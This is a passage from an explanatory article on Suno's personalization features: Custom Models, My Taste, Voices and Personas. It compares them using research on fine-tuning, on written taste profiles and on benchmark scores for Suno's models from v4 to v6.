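The other main failure is forgetting, in which a model gets better at the user's style and worse at everything else. In an example from *APT* (2025), an image model tuned on photos of one backpack may leave out the person when asked for a person with that backpack. Similarly, a music model tuned on folk songs might produce an acoustic guitar when asked for a string quartet.

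Researchers usually test for this by checking how well the output follows a prompt, as Plitsis and colleagues did. In one version of their experiment, they let DreamBooth change the part of the model that reads text as well as the part that makes sound. The output's likeness to the clips rose from 0.80 to 0.88, the highest in the study, but prompt match fell from 0.30 to 0.26, so the tuned model was harder to steer away from the clips.

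All their prompts included the new concept, so they measured only whether the model could combine the user's sound with something else. A full test of forgetting would also use prompts unrelated to the training songs and compare the tuned model with the original. A Suno user could run a small version by repeating the blind comparison with ordinary v6, using a prompt well outside their own style. One song from each would not be enough, because results can be hit-and-miss. *ACE-Step* (2025), the report on the first version of that model, compares its output to a lottery.

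Forgetting does limited harm on Suno because users can still choose the ordinary model from the same menu. It matters most to people who want their own sound in an unfamiliar genre. A folk singer trying a dance track, for example, needs a custom model that can still produce dance music.

The number of songs and their variety affect both failures. In Plitsis and colleagues' results for textual inversion, cutting the clips from five to three raised likeness from 0.81 to 0.86 and lowered prompt match from 0.25 to 0.20. We would expect this if the new word had come to stand for those three recordings instead of their shared style. With DreamBooth, both scores barely changed. The differences are small and have no margins of error, so they are only weak evidence that more examples help.

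The bottom row of the table shows that mixing quiet environmental sounds into the training clips improved both of DreamBooth's scores. When the background changes and the instrument stays the same, the program can learn which part matters. By the same logic, the usual advice to upload similar songs should apply only to the qualities the user wants to keep, and the songs should differ in everything else. Six folk songs that are all slow and in G major may produce a model that has trouble with a fast song in another key. The songwriter with eight folk recordings would do well to include her fastest one.

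It also suggests caution about adding instrumental versions or second takes to a small set. Each one repeats the song's melody and chords, so a single extra version means the model sees that song twice as often. Bralios and colleagues found 257 duplicated clips in their full training set and no outputs that copied them, which is mildly reassuring. But those duplicates were a tiny fraction of 45,000 clips, and an extra version makes up a much larger share of a six-song set.

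### What Suno's wait and song minimum suggest

Suno's instructions offer only indirect evidence of its method. The two-to-five-minute wait is long enough for a short training run. A LoKr adapter for ACE-Step can take about five minutes to train on a home graphics card, and participants in Ronchini and colleagues' study could run DreamBooth in as little as three. Suno has faster hardware but perhaps a larger model. The wait makes long training unlikely, but it fits every method described here. Even a style encoder, which would need only seconds, is possible because uploads and copyright checks also take time.

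The six-song minimum is weak evidence that Suno changes the model's weights. Rouard and colleagues' textual inversion worked from one song and their style encoder from a few seconds, so a company using either method would have less reason to require six. Training weights on very few songs makes the model more likely to copy them, which would be a good reason to set a minimum. The caption recommending 24 or more songs also suggests weight training, because the one new word learned by textual inversion can hold little of what so many songs would offer. But Suno may have chosen six because it gave better results in testing, whatever the method.

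The best guess is that Suno uses an adapter of some kind. Full fine-tuning is the least likely option because Suno has millions of subscribers and could have to store a vast number of complete model copies and rebuild them for each new version, while adapters are small and quick to retrain. The menu is also consistent with an adapter, since users select a Custom Model instead of typing a special word, just as the singing adapter for ACE-Step works whenever it is loaded.

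A user could narrow it down by uploading six recordings in a style that ordinary v6 handles badly even with a careful prompt, then asking the Custom Model for a new song in that style with a different melody and lyrics. If it succeeded repeatedly, textual inversion would be unlikely, because a new word can't add sounds that the model doesn't already have. Failure would be harder to interpret, since an adapter trained for a few minutes on six songs might also fail.

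## My Taste and the rewriting of style prompts

My Taste is much easier to check than a Custom Model because it changes only the style prompt, and users can read the changed prompt before spending any credits.

### From habits to a style prompt

Suno first builds a profile of the user from what they play and make on the site. In its release notes, Suno says it learns the user's "go-to genres, moods, and references", but it doesn't explain what counts as a reference. Gilliland, the podcast host who tested v5.5 in its first week, says Suno also uses likes and dislikes. He doesn't explain how he knows this, but it is plausible.

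When the user presses the Magic Wand at the top right of the Styles box, the expanded style prompt appears in the box to edit or use as is. The prompt reflects the user's profile only if the Style Augmentation setting is on. Suno had put a similar button in the same corner a year earlier, according to its *Creative Prompt Boosting in V4.5*, but that button apparently did not use a personal profile.

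In the notation used earlier for the three places to personalize a song, My Taste amounts to

$$y \sim p_\theta\big(y \mid w(x, m)\big),$$

where $x$ is what the user typed, $m$ is the profile and $w$ is the rewriting step. If this is right, a user could paste the wand's description into a friend's account and get equally good results there. Suno hasn't said what does the rewriting, but a language model is the obvious choice, since Suno already uses them to write lyrics.

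Here is an invented example. Two people type "slow acoustic ballad" and press the wand.

| Profile | Style prompt after the wand |
|---|---|
| Americana and country; nostalgic; low male voices | Slow country ballad, fingerpicked acoustic guitar, pedal steel, brushed drums, weathered male baritone, wistful |
| Bossa nova and vocal jazz; calm; soft female voices | Slow bossa nova ballad, acoustic nylon-string guitar, upright bass, light shaker, breathy female vocals, intimate |

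Both descriptions keep the user's three words, and the profile supplies whatever those words don't specify. The profile would add much less to a longer prompt that already named the singer and the instruments.

My Taste could be useful because short prompts tend to give generic results. The *Suno Guide*, based on work with v5.5 and earlier models, reports that "rock, energetic" produced ordinary pop-rock, while a prompt with six descriptors, including "distorted bass" and "shouted male vocals", produced ten songs with a recognizable shared sound. The guide attributes this to Suno filling every gap in a prompt with the most popular option. My Taste would fill some of those gaps with the user's own preferences instead.

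The same author found that prompts with more than about seven descriptors gave muddled results. He also advised against using the v4.5 button on an already detailed prompt, because it could dilute what the user had asked for. Both points probably apply to the wand too, though he doesn't report testing it.

### Reading and changing the profile

My Taste is on by default, including on free accounts. Users can view it, edit it or turn it off from the menu under their profile picture.

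Gilliland found that users can write the whole profile by hand, in up to 2,000 characters. He recommends doing this on the first day, with details such as overdriven guitars, a male baritone, and a tempo of 110 to 130 beats per minute. By his account, the wand uses the new text immediately. Suno has no habits to learn from in a new account, so if My Taste helps new users avoid generic songs, as the *Suno Guide* suggests, any early benefit has to come from a profile they write themselves.

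It isn't clear whether Suno leaves a handwritten profile alone, adds to it as the user makes more songs, or eventually replaces it. Users who keep a copy can check now and then whether the text has changed.

The automatic profile has a weakness because people also play and make music they don't love. Spotify's recommendations had the same problem. The company admitted in *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) that its systems had treated everything a listener streamed as representative of their taste, including a child's favourite theme song on repeat. It now lets listeners exclude particular tracks and playlists.

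Songs made on Suno may be even worse evidence of taste than songs streamed on Spotify. People use Suno for birthday greetings, jokes about friends and background music for videos. Someone who makes ten children's songs for a six-year-old's party may have no general interest in children's music. Suno doesn't describe any way to leave a single song out of the profile, so users have to correct the profile's text afterward or turn My Taste off before making the song.

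### Prompts typed without the wand

Gilliland reports that My Taste has no effect when users write their own style prompt and don't press the wand. This fits everything Suno has published about how the feature works. Other descriptions are less precise, such as The Decoder's statement that Suno "adjusts its output to match" the user's genres and moods, which could mean that My Taste changes every song.

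Roo's *Suno v5.5 changed the prompting rules*, from the newsletter Roo Knows, says that the model uses a person's history to decide whatever their prompt leaves vague, such as the amount of reverb, and that two users with identical prompts will therefore hear different tracks.

According to the newsletter, Suno gives different results every time for the same prompt, so two different tracks are not evidence of personalization. The newsletter's other evidence is that vague prompts produced noticeably better results after its author had used Suno heavily for months. He offers no comparison with a new account, and Suno may have improved the model for everyone in the meantime.

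Two people with very different profiles could test Roo's claim by each generating ten songs from the same short prompt without using the wand. If a third person could sort the 20 songs by account better than chance, that would support the claim. Until someone runs this test, Gilliland is more likely to be right, because Suno would have good reason to advertise a feature that improved all of a user's songs.

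My Taste remained available after the move to v6. The *Suno Guide*, updated on 2 December 2026, lists it on every plan, and Suno announced no changes to the feature in its release notes up to late November. But Suno does not mention My Taste in its v6 FAQ, and has not said whether the Variety slider uses the same profile when it alters style prompts.

### Do people prefer music made from a profile?

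Suno has not published any test of My Taste. The closest substitute is the PAG-Agent study by Mao and colleagues, which gives some idea of how much a good profile can help.

The researchers recruited 100 people from several countries. Each supplied ten favourite songs and personal details such as age, occupation, cultural background, Myers-Briggs personality type and how socially active they were. A language model that can process audio used eight of each person's songs and these details to write a profile, which summarized the person's taste and listed typical features of the music and styles to avoid. A second step turned the profile into instructions to Suno or ACE-Step for each track of an album.

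They compared this with two simpler methods. One used a generic prompt with no information about the listener. The other, direct prompting, gave a language model the same songs and details but had it write the music prompt without first creating a profile. The 50 people who later rated the albums came from the same group of participants.

| Method | Consistency | Specificity | Musicality | Liking |
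|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 0.56 | 0.41 | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| Direct prompting | 0.68 | 0.49 | 4.42 | 4.12 |
| With a profile | 0.75 | 0.63 | 4.40 | 4.76 |

The first two columns are automatic scores for the albums made with Suno v5. Google's Gemini wrote the prompts and judged the results. The last two columns are human ratings out of 5.

Liking rose by 0.44 points when the language model had information about the listener, and by another 0.64 when it first wrote a profile of the listener's taste before planning an album. The second gain is more surprising because the profile added no information. Perhaps writing it makes the model rely more on what the listener's songs have in common.

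But the profile method also planned each track separately, and listeners may have preferred its albums because they were better planned. The similar musicality ratings are evidence against this, since a better-planned album should also sound more musical. A stronger test would give some listeners an album made from another person's profile. If they liked it nearly as much as one made from their own, most of the gain would have come from planning. Mao and colleagues made that comparison only with automatic scores.

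### How the two automatic scores work

The consistency score measures how well an album fits its intended listener. A language model rates the listener's taste on six scales: emotional tone, energy, texture, sophistication, novelty and rebelliousness. Each rating consists of one of five levels and a short description. The model then rates the finished album in the same way, without knowing who it is for. When the vectors that represent the descriptions all have the same length, the researchers' formula simplifies to

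$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p(\Delta_i)\, s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the two descriptions on scale $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the two levels. The weight $p$ is 1 when the levels match, then falls to 0.90, 0.60, −0.09 and −1.70 as the gap grows from one level to four.

Large mistakes therefore lower the score sharply. If every pair of descriptions has a similarity of 0.8, an album that matches the listener's level on all six scales scores 0.80, while one that matches on five but is four levels off on the sixth (frantic where the listener prefers calm) scores only 0.44.

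The specificity score is the same fit minus how well the album suits everyone else, so that an album with broad appeal isn't mistaken for a personal one. People whose taste resembles the listener's count for less in the subtraction. Otherwise an album would lose points for suiting two people who both love bluegrass.

This adjustment makes the specificity scores hard to interpret on their own. A generic prompt contains nothing about the listener, so its album shouldn't fit that person better than anyone else, but it still scored 0.41 because the formula shrinks the other listeners' scores before subtracting them. It makes more sense to treat 0.41 as the baseline and look at the rise to 0.63.

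The consistency score had a correlation of 0.64 with people's liking, where 1 is perfect agreement, and −0.16 with musicality. Differences in the score can therefore account for about 40 percent of the variation in liking ($0.64^2 \approx 0.41$). That is good for an automatic measure of taste, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### How much personal information does it take?

In a smaller experiment with 25 people, Mao and colleagues tested which information mattered. The consistency score was 0.60 with favourite songs alone, 0.61 with personal details alone, and 0.74 with both. The corresponding specificity scores were 0.42, 0.47 and 0.62.

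The songs-only result of 0.60 is the most worrying one for My Taste, because Suno says the feature learns from listening and creating and doesn't mention age, occupation or personality. That result is barely above the 0.56 that a generic prompt scored in the main experiment, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

However, the comparison is biased against albums made from songs alone. The language model inferred each listener's taste from both the songs and the personal details, then judged the albums against that inferred taste. An album made from songs alone was bound to miss whatever the model had inferred from the details. If the model assumed that a 60-year-old accountant likes conventional music, it would mark down an adventurous album even if the accountant loved it. The researchers also tried a different language model as the judge, but this doesn't solve the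 problem because both models may share the same stereotypes.

People rated only albums from the full version, so nobody knows how much they would have liked the songs-only albums. My Taste has some advantages over eight favourite songs, because Suno can observe a regular user over hundreds of songs, and each time the user types at least a few words about what they want. A longer history may not help much, though. Mao and colleagues tried four to ten songs per person and got the best scores with eight.

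### How Spotify writes a taste profile

There is better evidence that ordinary listening data is enough for a useful written profile, though it comes from music recommendation, not generation. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Spotify runs for millions of listeners. It summarizes what each person plays, follows and hides, when they listen, and how often they try new things. A language model turns this summary into a few paragraphs about their taste in music, podcasts and audiobooks, and their listening routines.

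The researchers ran the check that is missing from the PAG-Agent listening test. They gave a language model five tracks, one of which the listener had gone on to play, and had it rank them by how likely the listener was to choose each. It earned 1 point for putting the right track first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on. Without a profile, the model averaged 0.656. With the listener's own profile, it averaged 0.776, and with a stranger's profile only 0.477. Random guessing would give

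$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15\right) \approx 0.457,$$

so the wrong profile was almost as bad as guessing. The written profiles clearly contain something specific to each person. The result is also a warning for families who share a Suno account, since a profile that describes someone else can be worse than none.

A written profile doesn't capture all of a listener's taste, however. Spotify also represents each listener as a list of numbers learned directly from their behaviour. In a separate ranking test, these numbers scored higher than the written profile (0.956 against 0.937), and the two together scored highest, at 0.962. Suno may likewise have more information about a user's taste than the wand can put into a style prompt.

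Spotify also stores what listeners say about themselves, such as a note asking for "more jazz", separately from what it infers from their listening data. It uses both the next time it writes the profile. If someone asks for more jazz but mostly plays country, the system can recognize the request as a wish to change and give it extra weight. If the two were mixed in one block of text, jazz might look like a minor interest.

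As Gilliland describes it, My Taste gives users one block of text to edit. This gives them more direct control than a note, since they can delete a wrong guess or rewrite everything. But Suno hasn't said whether it can still tell the user's own words from its guesses after an edit. If it can't, later updates could gradually bury what the user wrote.

Spotify also instructs its system not to guess sensitive traits and uses a filter to check the finished profiles for such guesses. PAG-Agent, by contrast, got its best scores by using age and cultural background. The participants in that study had agreed to share these details, but a commercial service that guessed them from someone's songs would raise more serious privacy concerns.

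### Pooled ratings and personal profiles

Before personal profiles, developers mostly used feedback to improve one model for everybody. An early example is MusicRL, a version of Google's MusicLM. Members of the public who used MusicLM got two 20-second clips for each prompt and could award a trophy to the one they preferred. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained a scoring model on 300,000 of these choices and used it to tune MusicLM. Not counting ties, raters preferred the new version to the original 74 percent of the time.

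This shows that people's tastes overlap a lot. A service that relied entirely on personal profiles would miss improvements that nearly everyone wants, such as cleaner sound or a better melody. Suno also pools feedback from users, and has paid them in credits to rate other people's songs.

But pooled choices predict individual ones poorly. MusicRL's scoring model picked the clip the user preferred 60 percent of the time, while guessing would get 50 percent right. The researchers judged 156 pairs themselves and also agreed with the users in 60 percent of cases. They contrast this with an earlier study of text summaries, in which people agreed about 73 to 77 percent of the time.

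Cideron and colleagues take the low agreement between listeners as a sign of how subjective music is, which is probably part of the explanation. But some of the disagreement may be indecision, since a person choosing between two short clips that are about equally good might choose differently on another day. To separate the two causes, they would have had to play people the same pairs twice. If listeners agreed with others 60 percent of the time and with themselves 90 percent, a personal profile could capture a great deal about their individual taste, but it could capture very little if they agreed with themselves only 65 percent of the time.

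### Does a profile narrow what people try?

A personal profile could pull users toward their own past tastes, whereas a shared model pulls everyone toward the average listener's. When Gilliland tested My Taste with a genre outside his usual range, the wand kept steering his prompts back toward his profile, so he recommends turning the feature off for experiments.

The effect could also build on itself. Suppose a songwriter wants folk in a share $s$ of her requests. When she asks for something else, the wand turns it into folk with a probability of $k$ times the share of folk already in her profile, $f$. If Suno then updates the profile from the songs she makes, the share after each round is

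$$f_{\text{new}} = s + (1-s)\,k f.$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $k = 0.5$, the share rises from 60 percent to 72, then 74, and settles at 75. With a weak pull of $k = 0.1$, it stops at 62.5 percent. With $k = 1$, it climbs toward 100, and she ends up with only folk. These numbers are made up, and Suno hasn't said whether it counts songs made with the wand toward the profile. But the example shows that such a loop doesn't have to end in a single genre. How far the share rises depends on how strongly the wand overrides what people type.

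The pull is probably fairly weak, because the user always types something first and can see the rewritten prompt. A songwriter who asks for techno and sees "fingerpicked guitar" in the box can delete the phrase. Spotify's listeners, by contrast, never see the songs that its recommendation system left out.

Requests for something new can also work well. When Fazelnia and colleagues added phrases such as "more jazz" to listeners' profiles, the share of the top 20 recommendations that fitted the request rose from 56 to 74 percent on average. This worked for all eight genres and moods they tested. This was a controlled test of the ranking system, so it doesn't show whether listeners enjoyed the change.

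Telling a system what to avoid is less reliable. In the same tests, "no electronic music" moved the recommendations toward electronic music, because the system matched the topic and ignored the "no". Spotify's *Taste Profile*, a help page for the version that listeners can see and adjust, says the feature can't apply rules such as "never show". Suno's wand may handle such instructions better if it uses a language model to read the profile, since language models usually interpret "no" correctly. But the music model still has to interpret the resulting style prompt. The *Suno Guide* calls negative instructions in style prompts unreliable, while Roo says they worked well on v5.5. Users who don't want saxophones would do better to put "saxophone" in Suno's separate Exclude box.

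A profile can also limit people if it doesn't change when their taste does. Spotify's written profiles hardly changed when the researchers regenerated them after three days and again after seven. That stability is desirable when habits stay the same, as they mostly did, but the researchers haven't yet tested how quickly a profile adapts when someone's taste changes.

Nobody appears to have measured whether My Taste leads people to try fewer kinds of music. A fair study would also have to choose a baseline. Without a profile, two users who type "slow acoustic ballad" may both get the same popular kind of ballad. With profiles, each might hear less variety from week to week, but their songs might differ more from each other's, so the music on Suno as a whole could become more diverse.

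Suno also offers some tools that do the opposite. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) presents v6-wild as a less predictable model for exploring new ideas, but only paying subscribers can use it. People on the free plan can turn My Taste off or write a profile with less about genre. A profile that describes a low voice, sparse verses and a slow build would let the wand personalize a techno prompt without turning it into folk.

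## How the two features differ from Personas, Voices and audio uploads

Suno users had several ways to steer a song before v5.5, and most are still available on v6. They differ in what they keep the same, which can be a melody, a singer, a passage of sound or a written description.

### The tools before v5.5

The style prompt is the oldest of these features. Custom mode already had one by January 2024, when Suno added a button that fills it with a random style. According to the *Suno Guide*, songs made from the same detailed prompt share a general character but vary in melody and arrangement.

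Suno introduced audio uploads in June 2024. According to Suno's *Audio Inputs* (2024), paying users could upload or record a clip of 6 to 60 seconds and have Suno continue the music from a point they chose. Free accounts got the feature 16 days later, according to Suno's *Audio Inputs for Everyone* (2024). In June 2025, Suno began letting subscribers upload whole songs of up to eight minutes.

An audio upload is the starting point for one new song, so a guitarist who uploads a riff and extends it should hear that riff in the result. A Custom Model is instead supposed to learn a style from at least six songs without repeating any of them. It also stays available in the menu for later songs, while the guitarist has to go back to the recording for each new one.

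Covers, which Suno added in September 2024, keep a song's melody and change its style. Users can also upload a hummed tune and turn it into a full arrangement, according to Suno's *Covers* (2024). Suno said that in its own tests the feature sometimes just returned the original song. Covers later kept more melodic detail and switched genres better, according to Suno's *v4.5 levels up creativity* (2025). A Custom Model does almost the reverse of a Cover, keeping the user's way of arranging while producing new tunes.

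Personas followed on 31 October 2024, according to Suno's *Introducing Personas* (2024). They save a song's voice, style and general feel for reuse. Other people can use a Persona unless its owner makes it private. The *Suno Guide* reports that a Persona keeps the tone of a voice and its basic delivery, such as breathy or raspy, but not its phrasing or melodies. A Persona works well with a new tempo or key but badly with a very different genre, such as a jazz singer in a death metal song.

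In December 2025, Suno updated Personas to make the singer more consistent from track to track, according to Whittaker's *Suno AI Personas Update (Dec 2025)*, a guide on a creator's blog. Personas began as a way to save a song's whole feel, but Suno now focuses more on the vocal and less on the backing track when it makes one.

Suno introduced the prompt enhancement helper with v4.5 on 1 May 2025. In an example from the *Suno Guide*, the helper expands "indie rock, energetic" into a description with driving electric guitars, punchy drums and an anthemic mood. It rewrites the same words differently each time, so only what the user typed stays constant. My Taste does a similar job using a personal profile.

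An earlier Suno tool, Inspire, is also based on taste. It makes a new song in the style of the user's favourite playlist, according to Suno's *V4.5*, a list of help topics. The user has to pick the playlist, while My Taste builds its profile automatically.

Suno added three sliders in June 2025. Weirdness runs from Safe to Chaos, with 50 percent as the normal setting, and Style Influence sets how closely a song follows the style prompt, according to Suno's *How to Use*. Audio Influence appears when the user supplies a recording. The sliders change how conventional the song is and how much the other inputs count, but they add no information about the user.

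*Suno's Style of Music Field and Style Influence Slider*, a companion article to the *Suno Guide*, gives an example with a six-part prompt for garage rock. With the slider at Loose, the fuzzy guitar sometimes came out clean and the shouting became more melodic. At Strong, the guitar and the shouting matched the prompt, and only the songwriting varied. A vague prompt like "rock, energetic" doesn't benefit in the same way, because following it more strictly still produces ordinary rock. These are one user's impressions of models that Suno has since retired, and the article doesn't say how many songs they are based on.

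### How Voices works

Voices starts with a recording of the user singing. They can record it on the spot, upload a file or choose a Suno song that already contains their voice. The clip can last from 15 seconds to four minutes, and the user picks the best two minutes of it, according to Suno's *Voices*. Unaccompanied singing works best, but Suno can isolate the vocal from backing music.

Suno then shows a short, random phrase for the user to read aloud. It checks that the user said the right words and compares the speech with the singing to confirm that both come from the same person. Because the phrase is random, someone who uploaded a famous singer's vocals couldn't pass the check with an old interview clip. Matching speech to singing is probably hard, since many people sound quite different when they sing, and Suno hasn't published how often the check makes mistakes.

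After the check, users can rate their own singing from beginner to professional. Suno doesn't explain what the rating does, but Gilliland found that it audibly changes the result. He recommends "professional" for people who want their voice kept as it is, and a lower level for those who want Suno to clean it up.

He also tested the full range of the Audio Influence slider on several songs and genres. At 25 percent, his voice was barely noticeable. Between 40 and 60 percent, it became recognizable and the songs were still usable. At 75 percent, the likeness was stronger but the sound became unstable, and at 100 percent, shimmering noises and other faults often ruined the song. He suggests starting at 50 percent.

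A common technique called guidance could explain this pattern, although Suno hasn't said whether it uses it. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the noise once with the reference recording ($\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$) and once without it ($\hat\epsilon_0$), and the program combines the two:

$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_0 + s\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}} - \hat\epsilon_0).$$

With $s = 0$ the recording has no effect, and with $s = 1$ it has its normal effect. Higher values exaggerate that effect, which strengthens the likeness at first but eventually pushes the sound beyond anything the model learned to produce. If the top of Suno's slider is well above $s = 1$, faults are likely at 100 percent.

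Gilliland's range conflicts with Suno's advice to set the slider "up fairly high". Suno's *Voices FAQ* also tells users to raise it if the songs don't sound like them. Their goals may differ, since Suno is advising people who can't hear their own voice in the songs, while Gilliland wanted songs he could use. He tested one voice, in the week of the release, and found that very deep male voices come through more weakly, so a bass singer may need more than 60 percent. Starting at 50 and raising the slider until faults appear would fit both pieces of advice.

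They also disagree about how much to record. Gilliland recommends 20 to 30 seconds in one steady tone. In *Your Voice, Reimagined*, a post on Suno's site, Phipps (2026) recommends at least a minute and says longer is better. Gilliland had bad results from a clip in which he sang in many different styles, so he may object to the variety rather than the length. If so, a minute or two of steady singing would satisfy both.

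Gilliland also found that the same settings in Voices gave a noticeably different voice from one song to the next, and that the likeness faded in the second half of a song. He considers the feature good for demos but not for finished vocals, and finds Personas somewhat more consistent. On v6, Suno recommends Max Mode, which uses more credits, to keep vocals consistent through a whole track. Suno hasn't published any measurements, and nobody seems to have repeated Gilliland's test on v6.

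A Voice comes from a real person, who has to pass the check, while a Persona comes from a finished Suno song and requires no check. The two are easy to confuse because the Voices button replaced the Personas button on the Create page, and Personas are now inside the Voices menu.

### Three meanings of "sounds like me"

When people say a song sounds like them, they may mean that it resembles the music they make (sound), that it is the kind of music they like (taste), or that they can hear their own voice in it (voice). These often go together, but a wedding singer may regularly perform songs she doesn't like.

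| Tool | Added | What it acts on | Lasts beyond one song? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style prompt | By January 2024 | Whatever the words describe | Only if reused | Input |
| Audio upload | June 2024 | Sound, from one recording | No | Input |
| Cover | September 2024 | The melody of one song | No | Input |
| Persona | October 2024 | A generated singer's voice, plus some style | Yes | Input |
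| Prompt helper | May 2025 | None of the three | No | Input |
| Inspire | 2025 | Taste or sound, depending on the playlist | Only if the user picks the playlist again | Input |
| Sliders | June 2025 | None of the three | No | How strongly other inputs count, or how conventional the song is |
| My Taste | March 2026 | Taste | Yes | Input |
| Voices | March 2026 | Voice | Yes | Probably input |
| Custom Model | March 2026 | Sound | Yes | Probably weights |

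The last column is partly inference.

Sound and taste are less clearly separated in practice, because My Taste also learns from the songs a user creates. Someone who makes only metal on Suno will probably get a metal profile, even if they prefer listening to other genres.

### Where the meanings pull apart

To make a new metal song, a metal guitarist who listens mostly to jazz needs a Custom Model built from his own recordings. If he listens to a lot of jazz on Suno, My Taste could work against him, because the Magic Wand might add a walking bass to his metal prompt. He can avoid this by writing the prompt himself. Jazz he listens to elsewhere won't affect My Taste.

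If he wants to make a jazz record instead, the wand can supply details he enjoys but has never had to name. His Custom Model would probably keep adding distorted guitars, so he should use ordinary v6. To mix jazz and metal, he could give his metal model a jazz prompt, though no tester has reported which has more influence when a Custom Model and a prompt differ this much.

A band that changes its singer can probably keep its Custom Model. If Gilliland is right that these models learn the music and not the voice, the new songs will still sound like the same band. A Persona made from an old song, however, preserves the former singer's sound. If the Custom Model also seems to favour the old voice, the band could try rebuilding it from instrumental versions, though the new model might handle singing less well.

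The new singer could set up a Voice, but she would have to read the phrase herself, and only she could use the Voice to make songs. She would need the band's model on her own account, and Premier subscribers can share Custom Models. Even then, she may not be able to use the model and her Voice in the same song. Suno tells users to check that "the Voice model" is selected in the model menu, where Custom Models also appear, and the menu may allow only one choice.

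Nearly every tool that draws on a producer's earlier work is a problem if he wants to leave an old style behind. A Custom Model trained on his old tracks would reproduce the habits he is trying to drop, and a My Taste profile based on his past songs would add those habits to his prompts. A Persona from that period would fill the Styles box with an old description. He would do better to use ordinary v6, turn My Taste off or rewrite it to describe the new style, and list his most persistent habits in the Exclude box. Raising Weirdness might also help.

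Covers could help him because they let him keep his melodies while changing everything around them. A song that still works in the new style was probably worth keeping. Once he has finished six tracks he likes, he can build a new Custom Model from them. He has to delete the old one only if all three slots are full.

Someone with strong taste and no recordings can't build a Custom Model in the way Suno intends, and doesn't need one yet. A handwritten My Taste profile is the best place to start. They could also collect songs they like in a playlist for Inspire, or save a Persona when Suno produces a singer they love. If they can hum a tune, a Cover can turn it into a song. Training a Custom Model on six quickly generated songs would do little for them, because the model would mostly learn Suno's defaults. A high Weirdness setting would also be counterproductive, since they already know what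 they want.

### A band, a singer and a song

Gilliland recommends using a Custom Model for the band, a Persona for the singer and a prompt for the individual song. In the notation used earlier, the combination is

$$y \sim p_{\theta + \Delta}\big(y \mid \text{prompt and lyrics},\ \text{Persona}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the changes that tuning makes to the weights. If Custom Models do change the weights, the combination makes sense technically, because the model and the Persona act at different points and neither has to replace the other.

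Without the Persona, the singer changes from song to song, so an album would sound like one band with several different singers. Without the Custom Model, Gilliland got a consistent singer over generic backing that sounded more like a series of unrelated bands. Someone who makes only instrumental music can leave out the Persona, and someone who wants the same singer in many genres may be better off without the Custom Model.

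The features' roles overlap because choosing a Persona also fills in the style text. If the Persona came from a slow country ballad, its description may still be in the Styles box when the user wants a fast song, so it's worth checking the text and deleting whatever belongs to the old song.

Whittaker warns that since the December 2025 update, the voice can also overpower the prompt. If genre or mood words seem to have no effect, he suggests cutting the prompt to one or two genres and one mood, making a short test song, and adding details back. He also recommends making the Persona from a clear, steady vocal passage without heavy effects or stacked harmonies. Taking that passage from a song made with the Custom Model may help, since the singer would already suit the band's style.

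Gilliland gives no numbers for the combination. The best test would use the same lyrics and prompt with both tools, with each one alone, and with neither. Ten songs from each of these four versions would cost 200 credits at the standard rate. Listeners who didn't know which version they were hearing could then judge whether two songs from the same version had the same singer, and whether they could be by the same band. If Gilliland is right, adding the Persona should mainly affect the answers about the singer, and adding the Custom Model should mainly affect those about the band. But if the songs with only a Persona already sound like one band, the style text that comes with the Persona may produce much of the effect he credits to the Custom Model.

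## Suno's models from v4 to v6 compared

A Custom Model, a Persona or a My Taste profile only adjusts a song, and the base model still determines most of the result. Suno released five versions of that model between November 2024 and September 2026. Outside tests show steady improvement up to v5.5 and no clear gain from v5.5 to v6.

### Five versions in two years

| Version | Released | What Suno said had improved |
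|---|---|---|
| v4 | 19 November 2024 | Audio, lyrics and song structure |
| v4.5 | 1 May 2025 | Covers that keep more of the melody and switch genres better; help with writing prompts |
| v5 | Later in 2025 | Overall quality ("the world's best music model") |
| v5.5 | 26 March 2026 | Arrangements, vocals and dynamic range, plus the three personal features |
| v6 | 9 September 2026 | Speed, expression, sound quality and control |

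Reviews from launch week are a poor guide to how the versions compare. Tom's Guide's *Suno v4 is out and this AI music generator is even better* called v4's songs "indistinguishable from human performances", but v4 came last when researchers later tested all five versions together. Jack Righteous' *Suno v5.5 Review for Creators*, from a blog for people who make music with AI, reports that users were split on v5.5, with complaints of hiss, distortion and flat vocals.

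### How well each version follows a request

In *MIRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all five versions on MuRA-Bench, a set of 100 music requests adapted from prompts people had typed into Mureka, a competing generator. For each request, a language model drafted a checklist of things a listener should be able to hear, and a music expert corrected it. The checklists contain 1,566 requirements, or about 16 per request.

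One request was for upbeat battle music for a role-playing game set on open plains, with flutes, wind textures and African drums. The flutes and drums went on the checklist as stated requirements. The experts also approved implied ones, such as a bright major key and drum patterns that build in intensity.

MusicFlamingo, an AI model trained to analyse music, then listened to each song and judged every requirement separately. It had to answer yes or no, and the researchers recorded how strongly it leaned toward yes:

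$$q = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers. A song's score is the average of $q$ over its checklist, and a generator's score is the average over its songs, multiplied by 100. If a song has four requirements with values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.35, it scores 75. A score of 75 therefore doesn't mean that the song met three-quarters of its requirements, only that the judge was on average 75 percent confident that it had met them.

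| Version | Overall | Stated | Implied | Instruments and voice | Rhythm | Harmony and melody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 76.2 | 64.7 |
| v4.5 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 73.2 | 69.4 | 76.8 | 65.9 |
| v5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| v5.5 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 83.3 | 70.9 |
| v6 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

From v4 to v6, Suno's models improved most on instruments and voice, gaining almost 14 points. They also improved about twice as much on stated requirements (10 points) as on implied ones (4.7 points). My Taste tries to fill in what users leave unstated by drawing on their profiles.

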